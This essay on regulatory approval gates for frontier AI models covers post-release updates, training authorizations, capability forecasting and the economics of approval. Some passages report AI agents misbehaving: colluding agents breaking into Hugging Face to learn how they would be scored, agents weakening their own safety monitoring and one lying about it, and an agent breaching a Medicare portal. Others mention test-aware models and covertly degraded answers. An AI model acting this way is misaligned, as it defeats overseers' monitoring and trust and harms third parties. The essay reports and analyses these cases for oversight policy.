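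Employees get access even earlier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models helped the company's engineers finish software migrations during pre-release testing. *Certified Safe* would also require approval for internal deployment. But the migrations show that testing a model and using it can be the same activity, which isn't usually true of an airliner.

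### How an approved model keeps changing

A developer can change Juniper after approval in several ways, most obviously by resuming training. Suppose the developer adds 6 × 10²⁵ operations three months after release, bringing the total to 5.6 × 10²⁶. If the law counted only the new operations, the update would fall under the 10²⁶ threshold and escape review, even if it made Juniper much more capable. Counting the total would cover every update, however trivial, because Juniper already exceeded the threshold. The proposal counts all training together and suggests that small changes to existing models might not need a Board, but it doesn't define "small".

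Fine-tuning makes the problem worse because it can change a model a lot with very little computing. Researchers have used it to cheaply remove the safety training from published models. The amount of computing used in an update is therefore a poor guide to how much the update matters.

Some changes don't alter the weights. Developers build software around a model, often called scaffolding, which gives it tools, breaks up its tasks or checks its work. One simple version runs the model many times on the same problem and submits only the best answer. *Certified Safe* also gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user has the model write out its reasoning step by step. This technique immediately improved every model capable enough to benefit. A similar discovery could make Juniper more dangerous a year after approval, even if the developer hadn't changed it.

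Safeguards change too, sometimes within days. When Fable 5 came out, a safeguard deliberately made its answers worse on some machine learning research without telling the user. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, researchers were furious and Anthropic quickly revised the safeguard. The revised system would refuse such requests or pass them to a less capable model, and notify the user either way. A company that had to wait months for approval of every change could not have responded so fast.

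### When is a changed model a new product?

Carpenter and Ezell cite this difficulty as one of their main reasons for doubting that drug approval would transfer easily to AI. A gate needs a clear definition of what requires approval. In drug regulation that is the molecule, more than the company that makes it. AI has no obvious equivalent of the molecule, which stays the same from one bottle to the next, as chemists can verify.

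The law could define the product as the exact set of weights. This is precise, because software can compute a short digital fingerprint of the file that changes if any weight does. But under this definition a trivial correction would create a new product, while new scaffolding would not. The law could instead define the product as the whole system that customers use, including its tools and safeguards. That is closer to what determines the danger, but developers change the system all the time.

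The choice matters for Anthropic's current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while approved organizations can apply to use Mythos for work in those fields. Approving the weights would cover both, while approving the system would treat them as two products, which seems right, since a criminal would learn much more from Mythos than from Fable. *Certified Safe* proposes something in between, in which the FAIA would approve a particular model for a particular kind of deployment. Anthropic would then need two deployment cards but could reuse much of the evidence.

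The definition also affects what a regulator can learn. When thousands of patients take the same drug, the FDA can combine their experiences to find a rare side effect. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this becomes harder as products multiply and differ from one another. If an incident exposes a flaw in one version of Juniper, officials must work out whether it also exists in the next version, in the one with different tools, and in the copy a customer has fine-tuned.

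A precise definition is also only useful if the regulator can tell which model a developer is running. *Certified Safe* warns that a developer might get one model approved and quietly deploy another, and counts this among the most serious unsolved problems for its scheme. One suggested remedy is to give each model an identifier, like the ones the FDA requires on medical devices. But someone using a model over the internet sees only its answers, not the model file, so checking that the identifier is accurate would still require inspections or technical checks inside the data center.

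### Who answers for changes made by others?

Juniper's customers will change it as well. A hospital might fine-tune it on medical records, and a software company might connect it to its clients' computers and add its own monitoring. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that a regulator might want to approve what these companies do, in addition to or even instead of what the developer does. But these companies usually have less money and expertise for testing than the developer, and they can't see its confidential information about the model.

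Drug law avoids some of this by making one company, the sponsor, responsible. The sponsor submits the application and answers to the FDA whether or not it discovered the drug. Juniper's developer could have the same role. The proposal moves in this direction by requiring tests that use whatever methods people will have in the planned deployment. If customers can fine-tune Juniper, the developer has to fine-tune it too, as a hostile customer would, and show what happens. The developer would then be responsible for changes it could foresee and chose to allow.

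This works fairly well while the developer keeps the weights, because it can watch what customers do and cut off those who misuse the model. It is much harder for an open-weight model, whose developer would have to show before release that the model will stay safe whatever anyone later does to it, even with techniques that may not exist yet. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell considered it an open question whether new methods could make models resistant to harmful modification. Without such methods, a strict approval rule would probably keep the most dangerous open-weight models off the market. Some supporters of gates would welcome that, but a law should do it explicitly, not as a side effect of a testing rule.

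### Rules for changes in other fields

Regulators of planes, medical devices and drugs don't restart the whole approval process each time an approved product changes, and *Certified Safe* wouldn't either. If Juniper's developer fine-tunes the model during the final tests, it has to repeat many of them. If it fine-tunes the model after approval to fix a safety problem, it notifies the FAIA, keeps the model on sale and repeats a sample of tests that depends on the size of the change. The proposal gives no comparable procedure for an update meant to make Juniper more capable. A developer would therefore have good reason to get approval first and then describe its improvements as fixes.

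Aviation has a more complete answer. Under federal aviation rules, a change with no appreciable effect on a plane's airworthiness is minor and needs little review. A major change needs approval, which can take the form of an amended type certificate. A manufacturer that lengthens the cabin, for example, must show that the changed plane complies with the rules, but it can concentrate on what the change affects. The manufacturer needs a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to reexamine nearly the whole design.

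This depends on tracing how a change to one part affects others. A model doesn't have parts in the same sense. Further training can adjust all of its weights at once, and training on one subject can alter its behavior on others. A regulator could copy the categories of minor, major and new, but would have to retest the model to sort changes into them, because the developer's description would not be enough.

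The FAA approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to a 1960s design, and new flight-control software contributed to both of the plane's fatal crashes. *Certified Safe* notes that Boeing persuaded the FAA in 2014 to exempt the plane from one of the requirements. If engineers can underestimate a change to an aircraft, whose parts they understand well, developers are at least as likely to underestimate a change to a model.

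Aviation also requires a company that makes a major change to someone else's plane, such as converting an airliner to carry freight, to get a supplemental type certificate in its own name. A company that turned Juniper into a specialized biology model could face the same requirement. It would need the developer's cooperation to run good tests, and the rule would be useless against people who download weights anonymously. But the rule would suit the fairly small number of known companies that make large changes to frontier models.

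The closest precedent for routine updates is the predetermined change control plan, which Congress added to the law on medical devices in December 2022. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA has issued guidance on using these plans for devices that contain AI, which manufacturers often want to retrain on new data.

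A change plan for Juniper could permit monthly fine-tuning as long as scores on a fixed set of tests for dangerous abilities stayed below agreed limits. This seems the most promising of the borrowed rules, and it would spare officials from reviewing many small updates. It works better for medical devices because they have a narrow purpose. The maker of a program that looks for tumors in scans can compare the retrained version's results with known diagnoses. Juniper has no single purpose, and its developer most wants to sell updates that add abilities nobody could fully describe in advance. A change plan would therefore cover maintenance but probably not the step from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2.

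Drug regulators make companies wait longer for some changes than for others. A company needs approval in advance for a major change, such as a new formulation, but can make a minor one and disclose it in its annual report. It can add or strengthen a warning on the label once it has notified the FDA, without waiting for approval. AI developers would need a similar exception for urgent fixes, because when users find a way around Juniper's safeguards, the developer should fix the weakness that day.

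However, it isn't always clear which changes add protection. Anthropic's revision of Fable 5 was fairer to honest researchers, because they now knew when the system was limiting its help. A malicious user would know too, and could rephrase the request. A rule that let protective changes take effect immediately would need to allow officials to reverse them later.

Applied to Juniper, these precedents might produce something like this:

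| Change to Juniper | Closest precedent | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| The developer blocks a newly found way around the safeguards | Stronger warning on a drug label | The developer notifies the regulator and goes ahead |
| The developer fine-tunes Juniper each month within agreed test limits | Change control plan for a device | The developer goes ahead under the plan and keeps records |
| The developer lets Juniper operate other software | Amended type certificate | The new feature waits for tests of what it makes possible |
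| The developer adds 6 × 10²⁵ operations of training | Amended or new type certificate, depending on the results | The update waits while the developer repeats all tests for dangerous abilities |
| Another company makes a specialized biology version | Supplemental type certificate | That company applies, with the developer's help |
| Someone alters downloaded weights, if Juniper is open-weight | None that works | The regulator has to consider this before the first release |

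The argument from phases is therefore strongest for a new model from a large training run. The start of training and the first release are events that a law can define and a developer cannot easily disguise. After release there are few natural stopping points, so lawmakers would have to create them by deciding how large a change in a model's abilities or safeguards requires another review. Otherwise, regulators would carefully review the version of Juniper released in the first week but give very little scrutiny to the version people were using a year later.

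## Why review a model before it is finished?

A regulator can learn the most about a model after training, when testers can run it. *Certified Safe* would still require approval before training starts, when officials have only plans and forecasts to judge. The argument for approval this early is that a model can do harm before release, because thieves can copy it and its developer can use it. Officials may also find it harder to refuse a finished model than a planned one.

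### Theft

A drug that fails in trials usually goes unused, and Carpenter and Ezell see little risk that anyone will seize it and use it for something else. But an AI model is worth stealing even if it never reaches the market. A thief could take a checkpoint saved during training, so the danger begins long before the final tests.

*Certified Safe* cites 2024 RAND research, which found that developers' security was inadequate and that even heavy spending might not keep out the best-resourced attackers, such as foreign states. A gate at release comes too late to help, because the developer may already have kept the weights in a poorly protected data center for months.

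This is a good argument for strong security before training, but officials wouldn't necessarily have to approve each model. A law could set standards for every data center that trains large models, and inspectors could check compliance. Carpenter and Ezell leave open whether approval should cover large training runs, some later modifications, or the operation of the data center. Officials might still review each model because better protection costs more, and the protection a model needs depends on how capable it will be. *Certified Safe* also accepts that a new regulator might begin with approval before release, and add approval before training once models become more attractive to thieves.

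### Harm inside the company

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating software.) METR, an independent evaluator, reported in its August *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about how OpenAI would score the evaluation. The attack happened during testing, so a rule about public release would not have covered it.

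By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On October 20 it described two recent cases of agents treating routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be harmless persistence but had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

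Nineteen cases can't show how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI runs a great many agents and chose which cases to publish. But the Hugging Face intrusion shows that an evaluation inside one company can harm another. The monitoring cases are also worrying, because a company would rely on monitoring to notice most other misbehavior.

It is less clear whether a regulator would have prevented the intrusion. It happened during a test, and an approval system would require more tests of that kind. An official who reviewed the plans might have asked how OpenAI kept the agents isolated, or might have accepted the same assurances that OpenAI's staff did.

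OpenAI has since added a gate of its own. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company strengthened the isolation of its research systems and began monitoring everything its GPT-6 Astra model does, including its written reasoning. Astra also had to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developer intends, before more employees could use it. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that a developer can stop and test a model before wide internal use without severely disrupting its research. The same procedure would become an approval gate if a regulator decided whether to allow wider use.

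### Why a finished model is harder to refuse

Suppose a developer expects to spend $1 billion on training a model and to earn $1.5 billion from it. If a regulator refuses the project before training, the developer loses $500 million in expected profit. If the regulator refuses the finished model, the developer has already spent the $1 billion and loses the $1.5 billion in expected revenue. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, but the later review gives the developer three times as much financial reason to lobby, argue or rush the tests.

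Developers may rush the safety testing of a finished model. *Certified Safe* gives an example from 2024, when OpenAI reportedly pressed its safety team to speed through testing to meet a launch date. Officials reviewing a finished model would feel pressure too, because customers and investors would be waiting for it. Changes are also easier to make before training. A developer that learns early that its model will probably be too helpful with dangerous biology can leave some of the biology out of the training data. If it learns this later, it might have to retrain the model.

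However, an early gate can create pressure to approve the finished model. A regulator that has authorized a billion-dollar project may hesitate to reject the result, since a rejection would suggest that it had misjudged the project. The developer may also treat the authorization as a promise. A law would need to make clear that permission to train gives no right to release.

### What the training authorization would require

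The application for a training authorization has five parts. The example below shows how they fit together, using an invented model, Juniper, and invented test scores.

The developer first describes the model's full design, its training data, and how customers will use it, marking anything it considers a trade secret. It then gives a timeline with the exact number of operations for each training stage, including pretraining, later training on sample answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful outputs.

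The third part contains the capability estimates, which the regulator would examine most closely. The developer predicts how well Juniper will score on particular tests at several checkpoints, and gives a tolerance range for each prediction. It might predict that Juniper will solve 40% of a set of hacking exercises halfway through training, with a range of 34% to 46%. It has to support its predictions with evidence, such as the performance of smaller models or the known effects of a design change. An unusual design can justify a wide range, which the developer then narrows as training proceeds.

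These estimates determine the safety measures in the fourth part. The developer tests Juniper throughout training, running quick tests often and the full set less often, so that it notices any sudden jump in capability. The measures must also include a buffer, so that they are still adequate if the model turns out somewhat more capable than expected. For Juniper, they might have to be adequate for a model that solves 55% of the exercises. Anthropic and OpenAI had already included similar buffers in their safety policies in 2023.

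The last part covers the security of each site. The regulator could rate data centers by the attackers they can withstand, either for each project or in advance. A center that can stop a moderately skilled gang might be secure enough for one model but not for another that a foreign intelligence service would try hard to steal. The requirements also cover the code that runs the model, employees' login credentials, and anywhere else the developer stores the model.

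If the regulator is satisfied, the developer can start training, and inspectors check from time to time that it is following the plan. Suppose that Juniper solves 58% of the exercises at the halfway point, which is above both the tolerance range and the buffer. The developer doesn't have to explain the surprise, which may be impossible, and it can regain the regulator's confidence by getting its revised predictions right. But if those predictions describe a model that the regulator would probably not have authorized, the regulator can halt the training.

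### The incentive to forecast accurately

*Certified Safe* argues that developers would have strong reasons to make accurate estimates. A developer that overestimates its model must pay for safeguards it doesn't need, and one that underestimates it risks a pause or closer scrutiny. Both consequences matter, but they don't always make an accurate estimate the developer's best option.

Suppose a more secure data center would cost Juniper's developer an extra $20 million, and a pause would cost it $100 million. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that Juniper will need the secure site. If it applies to use the cheaper one, its expected loss from a pause is 10% of $100 million, or $10 million. That is less than $20 million, so the developer expects to save money by applying for the cheaper site. It would choose the secure site only if the chance were above 20%. A regulator worried about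 foreign spies might think even 10% was much too high.

Officials could deal with this by basing the security requirements on the top of the developer's range and rejecting suspiciously narrow ranges. They could also make pauses longer, but longer pauses would give a developer more reason to test its own checkpoints leniently, so the regulator would probably have to run some of those tests itself.

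Companies sometimes pause without a regulator. Altman and Brockman wrote in November 2026 that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A legal duty to pause would at least apply to competitors in the same position too.

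### How well can developers forecast a model's abilities?

Developers are best at forecasting a model's loss. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is another way to express loss, and equals *e* raised to the power of the loss when the logarithms are natural. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely fragments.

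Loss falls fairly smoothly as training compute grows, roughly following L = L₀ + aC⁻ᵇ, where L is the loss, C is the compute, and L₀ is a floor that more compute can't get below. The developer trains several small models, fits L₀, a and b to their losses, and extends the curve to the planned large model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and helped discover these curves.

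But a regulator cares about what the model can do, which loss only partly predicts. Researchers who use small models to predict a larger one's test scores have come within two percentage points on some tests and missed by about seven on others. Some abilities can also seem to appear suddenly. Researchers disagree about whether these jumps are real or come from how the tests measure progress, but a sudden jump in a hacking score would be a problem for the regulator either way.

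Reinforcement learning makes forecasting even harder. According to The Rupture Brief, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have the same pretraining loss by Kaplan's figures, about 0.904. On Anthropic's internal capability index, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. The difference arose after pretraining, so a forecast based on loss would have missed all of it.

In early 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws on the assumption that progress would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. The industry's record supports this warning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers started to rely more on reinforcement learning. A forecast that extended the earlier trend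 would have been too low. A developer planning a single model has better information than the industry trend, but it could still underestimate the model's capabilities when it adopts a new training method.

*Certified Safe* partly accounts for this. It proposes that the developer train each pretrained checkpoint further before testing it, to bring out abilities the raw model doesn't show. This helps the regulator notice surprises quickly, but it doesn't make the forecasts in the original application reliable, and those forecasts are most of the evidence officials have when they decide whether training may begin.

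### Limits that rise in steps

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different way to control models during development. Developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, from tests on internal code that the company keeps out of its training data. The Rupture Brief reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. If these losses are in natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. A small error in setting a limit could therefore allow a very large change in what models can do.

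Eight days later, Altman and Brockman made the broader argument in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said these limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman want limits because people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding, even if its developer had aligned it perfectly.

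This is close to a series of approval gates without a regulator. Developers would stop at set points and wait for evidence, but The Rupture Brief points out that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks. A company that had spent a billion dollars to reach a limit would have to decide whether its own safeguards were good enough to go past it.

Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work together on shared measures. He argues that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, and that developers could easily game it. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so a score of 0.76 at Anthropic would not mean the same as 0.76 at OpenAI. A shared test would make the scores comparable, but developers would still have a reason to game it. Since a low loss would bring restrictions, a developer would benefit from making its model look worse on the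 test text while keeping its other abilities.

Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which the post says "may be a more dangerous path". Comparing GPT-4o with o1 shows how much they could gain that way.

Perplexity may still be an improvement on training compute, the measure most laws use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who makes this point. Much of the recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently, which a compute threshold doesn't measure. In a training authorization, loss would probably work best as an alarm. If Juniper's loss fell faster than its developer had predicted, officials would know early to run more tests, but they would need the results before deciding whether to halt the training.

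### What early review would cost

Training is also research, and developers often change their plans during it. The proposed authorization fixes a schedule, and a missed deadline may delay the final certificate. If officials applied this strictly, they would punish developers for responding sensibly to what they had learned. The compute threshold exempts most experiments, because researchers usually try ideas on small models first. For the large run itself, the regulator could hold the developer to its total compute, security measures and checkpoint tests, and let it change the rest if it gave notice.

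The regulator could also leak secrets. It would hold the designs, methods and forecasts of every leading developer, so a spy inside the agency could learn from all of them. *Certified Safe* notes that the FAA protects confidential aircraft designs and that thieves don't regularly obtain them. But stolen model weights would be easier to use, because a thief could run them on rented computers, while a stolen aircraft design isn't much use without a factory. Officials could lower the risk by examining models in the developer's own data center and never keeping a copy. They would still need secure systems and carefully vetted staff, or a gate meant to prevent theft could make it easier.

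Some reviews would concern models that never go on sale, because the results were disappointing or the developer only wanted them to help train a smaller model. Drug regulators accept a similar drawback. The FDA spends up to 30 days reviewing each plan to test a new drug on people. Most of those drugs never reach the market, but the FDA reviews the plans anyway because the volunteers face the risks regardless. Likewise, an AI model can be stolen or cause an accident inside the company whether or not it eventually goes on sale. If the gate's only purpose were to protect customers, though, reviewing models that are never sold would be a waste of time.

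### Would reporting be enough?

A lighter law would let developers train models and use them internally as long as they reported what they were doing. Lehane supports requiring developers to promptly notify, in writing, any organization whose security a model bypasses during development or evaluation, if the model then reaches or damages protected systems or confidential information. OpenAI also wants federal rules on reporting other serious incidents.

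Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes more regular disclosure. Companies would publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have.

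These duties would solve a real problem. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 and that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Prompt notice would have let officials respond months earlier, but it would not have stopped the breach. If a model's weights were stolen, notice would come after the thief already had a copy.

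Reports can also come before anything goes wrong. *Certified Safe* recommends considering checkpoint estimates in any system for overseeing training, with or without a gate. If Juniper's developer had to send its forecasts and results to CAISI, officials would hear about a surprising model while it was still in training. They would need a legal power to intervene, but the developer wouldn't ordinarily have to wait for permission. Together with compulsory security standards, this arrangement would provide much of what a gate at the start of training offers, with less burden on research.

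The case for making a developer wait is stronger once the model exists and employees are about to use it widely. Officials could then judge test results, and a refusal could still prevent harm inside the company. But this gate would be harder to enforce than one before training. Few data centers can handle a very large training run, so officials have a good chance of detecting an unauthorized run. A developer could let its engineers start using a newly trained model the same day, however, and the regulator might never know unless it had inspectors inside the company or an employee came forward.

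## Can an approval regulator learn what the developer knows?

By the time a developer applies for approval, its staff have watched the model for months. They have seen the training records, the strange behavior they corrected, and the tests they repeated or dropped. They also know how hard they tried to make the model do something dangerous. A dangerous model that was poorly tested can get the same score as a safe one that was tested thoroughly, and an official who sees only the score can't tell which is which.

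*Certified Safe* argues that developers knowing more than regulators is a reason for approval gates. It claims that AI developers volunteer too little about safety, and would share more if they had to earn a regulator's trust to get their products approved.

### Why voluntary disclosure leaves gaps

Economists have long argued that companies should disclose almost everything even if no law requires it. If customers treat silence as bad news, the company with the best results will publish them. The company with the next best results will then publish too, so that customers don't assume its results are worse than they are, and so on down the ranking.

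This works only if customers know which tests a company has run and care about the results. Both are doubtful for the dangers that gates are meant to prevent. Outsiders often don't know that a test took place, so they can't notice that its result is missing. And a customer who wants help with software loses nothing directly if the same model would help a stranger make a weapon.

Carpenter and Ezell found in 2024 that frontier developers' documentation was inconsistent and incomplete, and that some internal testing might have no written record. They contrast this with American banking, where regulators see hundreds or thousands of figures on each institution every quarter, and government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. But banks have compliance departments and reporting systems largely because the law requires them, and similar requirements might make AI companies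 easier to observe.

A bigger problem is that a company may choose not to find out how dangerous its product is. It can then disclose everything it knows and still tell the public very little.

### A worked example

Suppose a new AI model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and the developer and the regulator both know this. Releasing it benefits society by 20, including a profit of 10 for the developer, but a dangerous model also does harm of 200. If the model does harm, the courts can make the developer pay at most 10, because that is all it has. A test costs 1, catches 80% of dangerous models, and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones.

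Without a gate, the developer can release the model untested and expect a payoff of 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 7. Society's expected payoff is 20 − 0.3 × 200 = −40.

The developer has no reason to pay for the test first, because it would release the model whatever the result. A failed test would raise the chance that the model was dangerous to 77%, but the developer would still expect to gain 10 − 7.7 = 2.3 by releasing it.

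Now suppose a regulator approves a model only if the risk is below 10%, the point where society breaks even. The untested model is too risky, so the developer has to test it or give up. Out of 100 models like this one, 70 are safe and 63 of those pass, while 30 are dangerous and 6 of those pass. So 69% of models pass, and the risk after a pass is 6 in 69, or 8.7%, which is low enough for the regulator to approve them. The developer's expected payoff is 6.9 − 0.6 − 1 = 5.3, which makes the test worthwhile. Society's expected payoff is 13.8 − 12 − 1 = 0.8.

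Nearly all of society's improvement comes from stopping bad releases. A complete ban would have raised society's payoff from −40 to 0, and testing adds only another 0.8. Testing matters more for a safer kind of model. If the chance of danger were 5%, society would expect a gain of 10 from an untested release, and the regulator's 10% rule would allow it. Requiring the test would raise the expected gain to 14.3, which is a reason for a law to require testing as well as set a limit on risk.

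The result also depends heavily on how good the test is. If it catches only 60% of dangerous models, 12 of them pass along with the 63 safe ones, and a model that passes still has a 16% chance of being dangerous. That is too high for the regulator to approve anything, so the developer doesn't bother to test and the gate becomes a ban. With these numbers, a single test has to catch about 77% of dangerous models before the regulator will approve any model.

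The developer might avoid the ban by adding a second test. The table includes cases where a model that passes one test then takes a second test of the same quality.

| Rule | Models released | Risk among released models | Developer's payoff | Society's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100% | 30% | 7 | −40 |
| Gate, one test that catches 80% | 69% | 8.7% | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| Gate, two tests that each catch 80% | 58% | 2.1% | 4.0 | 7.5 |
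| Gate, one test that catches 60% | None | None released | 0 | 0 |
| Gate, two tests that each catch 60% | 62% | 7.8% | 3.9 | 0.95 |

The figures for two tests apply only if the tests' errors are unrelated. A dangerous model that behaved well whenever it recognized a test could pass both, and the second would then add little information.

### When should a regulator stop learning?

Political scientists and economists worked out much of the theory of approval, usually for drugs, before anyone proposed approval for frontier AI. Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) treats approval as a decision about when to stop collecting evidence. The regulator starts with a rough estimate of a product's danger, then sees a series of noisy trial results. Patients and the company want a quick decision, but approving a dangerous product damages the regulator's reputation, and a later recall doesn't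 repair it.

The regulator's uncertainty after time t is S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²), where s is the initial uncertainty and σ² is the noise in the results. If both equal 4 and t is in months, uncertainty falls from 4 to 2 in the first month, to 1.3 in the second and to 1 in the third. The regulator learns less from each month of waiting than from the one before. Its best policy is to approve when the estimated danger falls below a threshold that is strict at first and relaxes as there is less left to learn. A sensible regulator will therefore sometimes delay a product whose benefits already seem to exceed its dangers.

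The theory also helps explain why established companies have an advantage. Officials are less uncertain about a company that has applied often, so they approve its products faster. Within limits, this is true even if the company has a worse safety record than a newcomer. A regulator of frontier models might therefore decide faster on OpenAI's models than on a more careful startup's, even without favoritism.

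But this theory assumes that the company has no private knowledge and that the results arrive whether or not the company likes them. It therefore explains why a regulator should be patient, but not how the regulator could learn what a company is hiding.

### How a veto can reveal private knowledge

In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting (2007) model a company that has a better estimate of its product's quality than the regulator does, though neither knows the true quality. The company can run up to two public experiments, each of which costs money and either succeeds or fails. It can also pay to apply for approval, or give up. The company profits from some products that fall short of the regulator's standard.

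For example, suppose the regulator requires an expected quality of at least 0.32. Only the company knows whether its product is good, with an expected quality of 0.30, or poor, with 0.20. Under the theory's rules for updating, one successful experiment could raise a good product to 0.36 and a poor one to 0.27. A poor product would need two successes to pass the threshold, reaching 0.33. After one success, the regulator would like to approve a good product and refuse a poor one, but it can't tell them apart.

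If the regulator approved every product with one successful test, companies with poor products would apply too. If poor products are common enough, the regulator does better by randomly refusing some applications that have only one success. It refuses just enough that a company with a poor product gains no more by applying than by testing further or giving up. The regulator therefore learns part of the company's private information indirectly, from whether the company is willing to keep paying for tests.

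The veto lets the regulator pick out the best products from a group that it would otherwise have refused entirely. Developers abandon the worst ones before applying. Products just below the standard are harder to screen out, so the regulator still approves some bad products and rejects some good ones.

Drug records broadly fit the idea that selection happens early. Carpenter and Ting had reliable clinical data on 16,723 drugs, of which companies had submitted only 2,789, or about one in six, to the FDA. The others had been abandoned or were in an uncertain state of development, so a count of formal rejections would miss most of the products that never reach the market. Many of them probably failed for scientific or commercial reasons, however, so the figure doesn't measure how much the veto deterred companies.

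The theory also predicts that bad products approved after short testing are more likely to come from large companies, which can run experiments cheaply, while those approved after long testing are more likely to come from small ones. Carpenter and Ting found some support for this in FDA approvals, though only from observational data. If the same pattern held for AI, a regulator that reviewed models quickly would need to be especially careful with the largest developers.

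Whether a developer applies also depends on how much release is worth to it. In the worked example, suppose the developer privately knows that its model is dangerous and will certainly do harm. The model has a 20% chance of passing, but if it passed, the developer would gain 10 from release and pay 10 in damages. Applying would lose it the cost of the test, so it wouldn't apply. If release were worth 18, however, the developer would expect to gain 0.2 × (18 − 10) − 1 = 0.6 by applying, so it would apply.

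*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) warns that applicants may exploit a regulator that ignores their profit motive. A fixed pass mark that deters applications for dangerous products when approval is worth little may attract them when approval is worth a lot. Frontier models can earn billions of dollars, and most individual tests cost far less. So a regulator could rely on the cost of testing to discourage bad applications only if the tests were hard to pass or the penalties were large.

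### Who should decide when there is enough evidence?

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani 2019) starts with a company and an evaluator who have the same beliefs about a product. The company pays for research and wants approval whether the product is good or bad. The evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Everyone sees the results, so the company can't conceal them, but it can stop the research.

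If the company chooses when to stop its research and then makes a single take-it-or-leave-it request, it will stop as soon as it has enough evidence to persuade the evaluator. In the worked example, it would stop once the risk fell to 10%. An evaluator who can ask for more evidence will set a higher standard, partly because the company pays for the research. But a higher standard also makes the company give up sooner when early results are bad.

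Both the evaluator and the company do better if the evaluator commits to a standard in advance. The evaluator then chooses a more lenient standard than it would if it kept asking for more evidence, because leniency encourages the company to continue its research. This supports the FAA's practice of agreeing on tests before a manufacturer carries them out. Frontier developers would have a similar reason to want published standards, even if they disliked having a regulator.

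Another result weakens the case for gates. When research is expensive or delay does enough harm, society can do better by letting the company decide when to stop research. A strict regulator doesn't count the company's costs or profits, so it requires too much research and the company abandons some good products. If research were free and delay harmless, a regulator that committed to a standard would make no mistakes, while leaving the company in control would put too many harmful products on the market.

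However, the evaluator in the theory can still turn down the request, so letting the company decide when to stop is not quite the same as letting it release whatever it likes. In the early history of drug regulation, doctors and patients had that role, since they could choose not to use a drug. The people at risk from an AI-assisted biological attack have no such choice, because someone else would be using the model. The result is therefore a better argument against slow approval of products that mainly endanger their users than against gates for catastrophic risks.

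AI companies can still give up on projects. Suppose that each test in the worked example costs 4 instead of 1, and the regulator requires two passes on tests that each catch 80%. The developer's expected payoff falls to −1.1, so it drops the project, although finishing it would have been worth 2.4 to society. If the government paid 1 toward each test, the developer would expect a payoff of 0.6 and go ahead.

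*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) proposes such a system, in which a developer runs a trial in stages and the regulator pays part of the cost. The paper tests the system in simulations based on public data about antibiotics. New antibiotics are often worth more to society than to the company that sells them, so subsidies make sense there. Leading AI developers expect large profits and need less encouragement, although a subsidy could matter more for a small developer with a useful model.

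### Does approval make people more willing to use a product?

Approval can also produce information that users want. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, combine Carpenter and Ting's approval process with a market. Consumers use one product at a time, learn about it from experience, and can switch at a cost if it disappoints them. They are risk-neutral, so they care only about how good a product is on average.

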